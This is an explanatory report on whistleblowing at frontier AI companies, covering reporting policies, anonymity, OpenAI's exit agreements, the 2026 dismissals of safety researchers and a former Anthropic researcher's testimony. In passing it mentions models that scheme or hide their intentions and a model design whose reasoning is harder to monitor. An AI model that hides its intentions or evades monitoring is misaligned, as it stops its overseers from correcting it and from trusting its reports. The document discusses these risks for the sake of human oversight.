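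A journalist can reach the public within days, and publicity can pressure a company to act when it has ignored its own staff. But in the United States, going to the press is the least protected choice, and the source can't control which details appear. A careful reporter will keep a source's name secret but can't stop the company from checking who opened a leaked document. The press makes most sense for someone whose information isn't confidential or who has tried the other channels without success. Someone who starts with a manager can still go to a regulator or a newspaper later, but nobody can withdraw a published story. If the danger is immediate or the company might destroy evidence, going straight to a regulator is easier to justify.

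### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on reporting concerns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Possible breaches of law or company policy; serious health or safety risks to customers, society or OpenAI | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks |
| Anonymity | A telephone and web line, open at all hours | An anonymous route, promised in the 2024 version of the scaling policy |
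| Investigators | Compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams; the board's audit committee may hear of some cases | The officer in charge of the scaling policy, or board members if the report concerns that officer, under the 2024 version |
| Retaliation | Banned against people who raise concerns in good faith or take part in an investigation | Banned against people who report a breach of the scaling policy |

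OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a better scope for staff than Anthropic's published policy, because it includes serious dangers that break no rule. Anthropic's policy covers only one framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies, found it unclear how that policy fits with Anthropic's other internal rules. An employee worried about something outside the framework would have to ask how the rules apply, and asking might reveal the concern.

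Neither company promises that an outsider will investigate each report. Anthropic commits to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, though AIWI had no details of what those reviews measure. At OpenAI, the security team helps handle reports of possible violations, according to the summary OpenAI (2026) published with its policy. Security teams usually investigate leaks too, so an employee who had discussed a danger with an outside researcher might hesitate to use the channel. An outside law firm that reported directly to the board would remove that worry.

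OpenAI also tells staff they can report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. It still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets outside such protected disclosures.

Other companies disclose much less. In two 2025 company surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI answered that its policy was not public, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also called Z.ai, preferred not to answer. Anthropic published its policy after the second survey, in November, when the institute's staff still recorded it as non-public. When OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, AIWI wrote that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs. Google's general code of conduct bans retaliation, but a researcher may not be able to learn from a general code whether a warning about a scheming model counts,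 or who would investigate it. California now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, whether or not they publish their policies.

AIWI grades companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. A company that publishes only a general statement against retaliation and a hotline number is at level zero, the lowest. At the next level, the company publishes the full policy, including who is covered, who investigates, how long each stage takes and how to appeal. A higher level requires evidence that the system works. This evidence matters most to someone deciding whether to use the hotline, because a company can quickly write an excellent policy without following it.

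### Staying anonymous

A report can be anonymous, so that even the recipient doesn't know who sent it, or confidential, so that the recipient knows but promises not to tell. Anonymity protects the sender better against a careless or hostile recipient, but it also makes the report easier to ignore, because an investigator who needs more detail may have nobody to ask. Some hotlines solve most of this problem by letting the two sides exchange messages without names.

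Anonymity depends heavily on how many people could have written the report. If 40 engineers know about an unmonitored script but only three have complained about it in the team's chat, the company will suspect those three first. Leaving out the exact date, or an unusual phrase the writer often uses, may protect the writer more than using an encrypted form does.

Reporting anonymously can also weaken a retaliation claim, because the worker has to connect the punishment to the report and the company can reply that it never knew who made it. A worker who wants to stay anonymous but keep the option of a claim could have a lawyer record the date and contents of the report. The SEC accepts anonymous tips and will pay an award for one if a lawyer submits it.

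Reporting as a group makes it harder for a company to single anyone out. After the attack on Hugging Face, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, 394 of them from OpenAI. But employees can easily organize this way only when they are expressing an opinion. If only four people know about a hidden test result, one who wants to report it as a group has to approach the other three, any of whom might inform a manager.

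### Support groups and surveys

AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and evidence of how well those policies work. It sent OpenAI an evaluation of OpenAI's 2024 policy before the company issued the 13-page revision, although OpenAI told AIWI that the revision had already begun. AIWI also offers a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts technical questions. This is useful for someone who isn't sure whether an odd result is dangerous, provided the question contains no secrets.

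Several broader organisations also help whistleblowers. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group, represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal research from Facebook. The Signals Network offers legal, psychological and practical support. Psst.org runs an encrypted store where workers can deposit information and wait until somebody else from the same company deposits something similar. An employee should check who can read a deposit and whether lawyer-client confidentiality covers it, because the law doesn't automatically protect disclosures to a supportive organisation.

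The Future of Life Institute's surveys asked companies about their policies, so they can't show whether staff trust those policies. The 394 OpenAI signatures can't show how widely staff agreed, because they leave out anyone who agreed but was afraid to sign. Finding out would require an anonymous survey that asks a random sample of staff whether they had seen a serious problem, whether they had reported it and what happened next. Answers from former staff would be especially valuable, since a company's own survey misses anyone it has pushed out.

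### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who didn't sign within 60 days could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the events where they could sell their equity. For many researchers, this equity was worth far more than their savings, which gave them a strong financial reason to stay silent.

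Vox revealed the terms that month. Sam Altman acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said OpenAI had never used it, and promised to change the documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, had been prepared to lose most of his family's wealth.

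On 4 June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints, asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing such criticism by withholding money that people have earned;
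- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

The last request was the most ambitious because a company would have to accept an employee's judgment that its own channels had failed. OpenAI's current policy doesn't grant it. The signatories partly addressed this difficulty by saying that public disclosure would be unnecessary once an adequate anonymous process existed.

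Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories gave few details of the dangers they had seen. The agreements they were protesting against partly explain the lack of detail, but outsiders still could not judge how serious the problems were. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline had opened in April, before the Vox report and the letter.

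In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged reports to the government, according to a press release by Luskin (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the same agreements on 1 August. By October, OpenAI had published its first policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which let staff take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline. That summer, Anthropic also ended its own limited use of agreements that barred criticism. Grassley introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill the following year.

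These reforms mostly concerned people who were leaving and did less for people who wanted to stay. Before the reforms, in April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. By Aschenbrenner's account, retold in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the supposed leak was a safety planning document that contained nothing sensitive and went to three outside researchers for comment. Aschenbrenner said the real cause was a memo to board members about weak security. OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns did not lead to the dismissal. Whichever account is right, a researcher who consults outsiders can give a company grounds for dismissal that have nothing to do with equity or exit papers.

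### The dismissals of October 2026

A similar dispute arose on a larger scale when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

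| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied how well people can monitor models through their written reasoning; METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and nobody said which message was wrong |
| Balesni | Tested models' alignment; helped investigate the attack; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Managers knew about the work, and the shared material contained no company secrets |
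| Wang | Helped lead the work on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it on request |

Korbak said the explanation was only verbal and that a security guard then took Korbak's badge. Wang admits accidentally opening a sensitive email in an inbox that mixed the executive's messages with Wang's own, but reported it to the executive within minutes.

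Korbak and two colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree to limits on such designs. They also wrote that OpenAI was still inventing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry, and that Korbak had followed the rules as they stood.

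They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied the next day with few specifics. It repeated that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and the problem went beyond contact with an outside evaluator, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

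Both sides agree on the dismissals, the three people's roles and the fact that OpenAI accused them of mishandling information. Wang's own account confirms the email incident. The two sides disagree about whether the conduct broke any rule and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for it. The public hasn't seen the rules as they stood in the summer, the messages to METR or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, so outsiders have no good basis for choosing a side. OpenAI may have legal and privacy reasons for withholding details about former staff, but it could still show the evidence to an independent lawyer, who could publish a conclusion without the details.

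Both accounts may be partly right. Staff in a fast-moving investigation often share information before anyone has written a rule about it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed its managers. If so, publishing the rule would settle only half of the dispute.

The law may offer little help even if Korbak's account is entirely accurate, because California probably doesn't protect messages to an outside auditor. A claim would be stronger if it rested on a warning Korbak had given to someone inside OpenAI.

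Other staff who deal with auditors have to share non-public information, often quickly and in informal conversation, and the company can decide afterwards that they shared too much. They can protect themselves by asking for written permission that lists what they may discuss and names one person who can approve exceptions, and by confirming spoken approvals by email the same day. If their manager refuses to write anything down, that is useful to know before they risk sharing information.

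The complete record of what each employee told an auditor provides this protection, but it also lets the company see who revealed the embarrassing parts. Auditors therefore need a recorded route for routine material and a confidential one for concerns, and the company has to promise in writing not to punish people for using the confidential one.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors in November. The worry about narrower access was better founded, because OpenAI restricted some assessors' conversations with employees.

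### The "Anthropic whistleblower"

A video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) concerns testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", almost certainly Jacob Coxon. Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October and was the only former Anthropic employee among the three researchers who spoke there. CBS News had covered Coxon's resignation the month before in *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*.

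Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and resigned on 8 September with a series of posts accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so had no stake in the company's value. That makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing. It also shows that an ordinary vesting schedule gives employees a financial reason to delay speaking out, even without a harsh exit agreement.

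At the hearing, Coxon said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Coxon also told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. The forecast got most of the attention, but the claim about code is more useful to an auditor, who could test it by randomly sampling recent changes and checking how long anyone spent reviewing each one.

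Coxon is a whistleblower in the everyday sense of an insider who warns the public. Whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of a particular hidden incident or breach, whereas Coxon's testimony described a general danger and a careless culture. Coxon had also already resigned, so Anthropic could not threaten dismissal.

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. Members of Congress called for new rules that week, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Within days Altman and Amodei had said that development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon's warning was not the only cause of this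 response, since the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many of the same people. A warning from an unknown researcher in a quieter month might have received little attention.

Coxon testified voluntarily, while Turner and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the witness is answering a legal order rather than volunteering information. A lawyer should still check which questions the subpoena covers. Its effect also depends on the body that enforces it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ignored its subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court.

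### How often reports lead to retaliation or action

Concerns that a manager fixes usually don't make news, so the publicized dismissals and resignations can't show how reporting normally turns out. Research on other industries gives a rough idea, though its figures vary widely.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure probably overstates the risk of making an ordinary internal report, because these were major scandals in which the whistleblower's name became public.

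The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, surveys workers about all kinds of misconduct. In its survey for 2020, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Workplaces are unlikely to have become that much harsher in three years, so the result may depend heavily on what the questions count as retaliation. Being treated coldly by a manager and losing a job are both real harms, but someone deciding whether to report needs to know which is more likely.

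NAVEX, which sells hotline software, found that the typical organisation substantiated about 45% of the internal reports it closed in 2023, meaning that an investigator found at least part of the allegation to be true. The figure doesn't show whether companies fixed the problems. Most of the reports concerned matters such as harassment or expenses, where investigators know what evidence to look for. An investigator asked whether a model is hiding its intentions would have a much harder time and might close the case as unproven.

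Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies whose staff used internal hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may only be because better-run companies have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals. Still, if a company has thousands of employees and known incidents, a safety hotline that has received no reports in a year is a bad sign.

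AI companies could replace much of this guesswork by publishing how many safety reports they received in a year, how many they confirmed, how long the investigations took, and how many of the people who reported under their own names still worked there 12 months later. The last figure might identify someone at a small company, but a developer with several thousand staff could safely publish it as a range.
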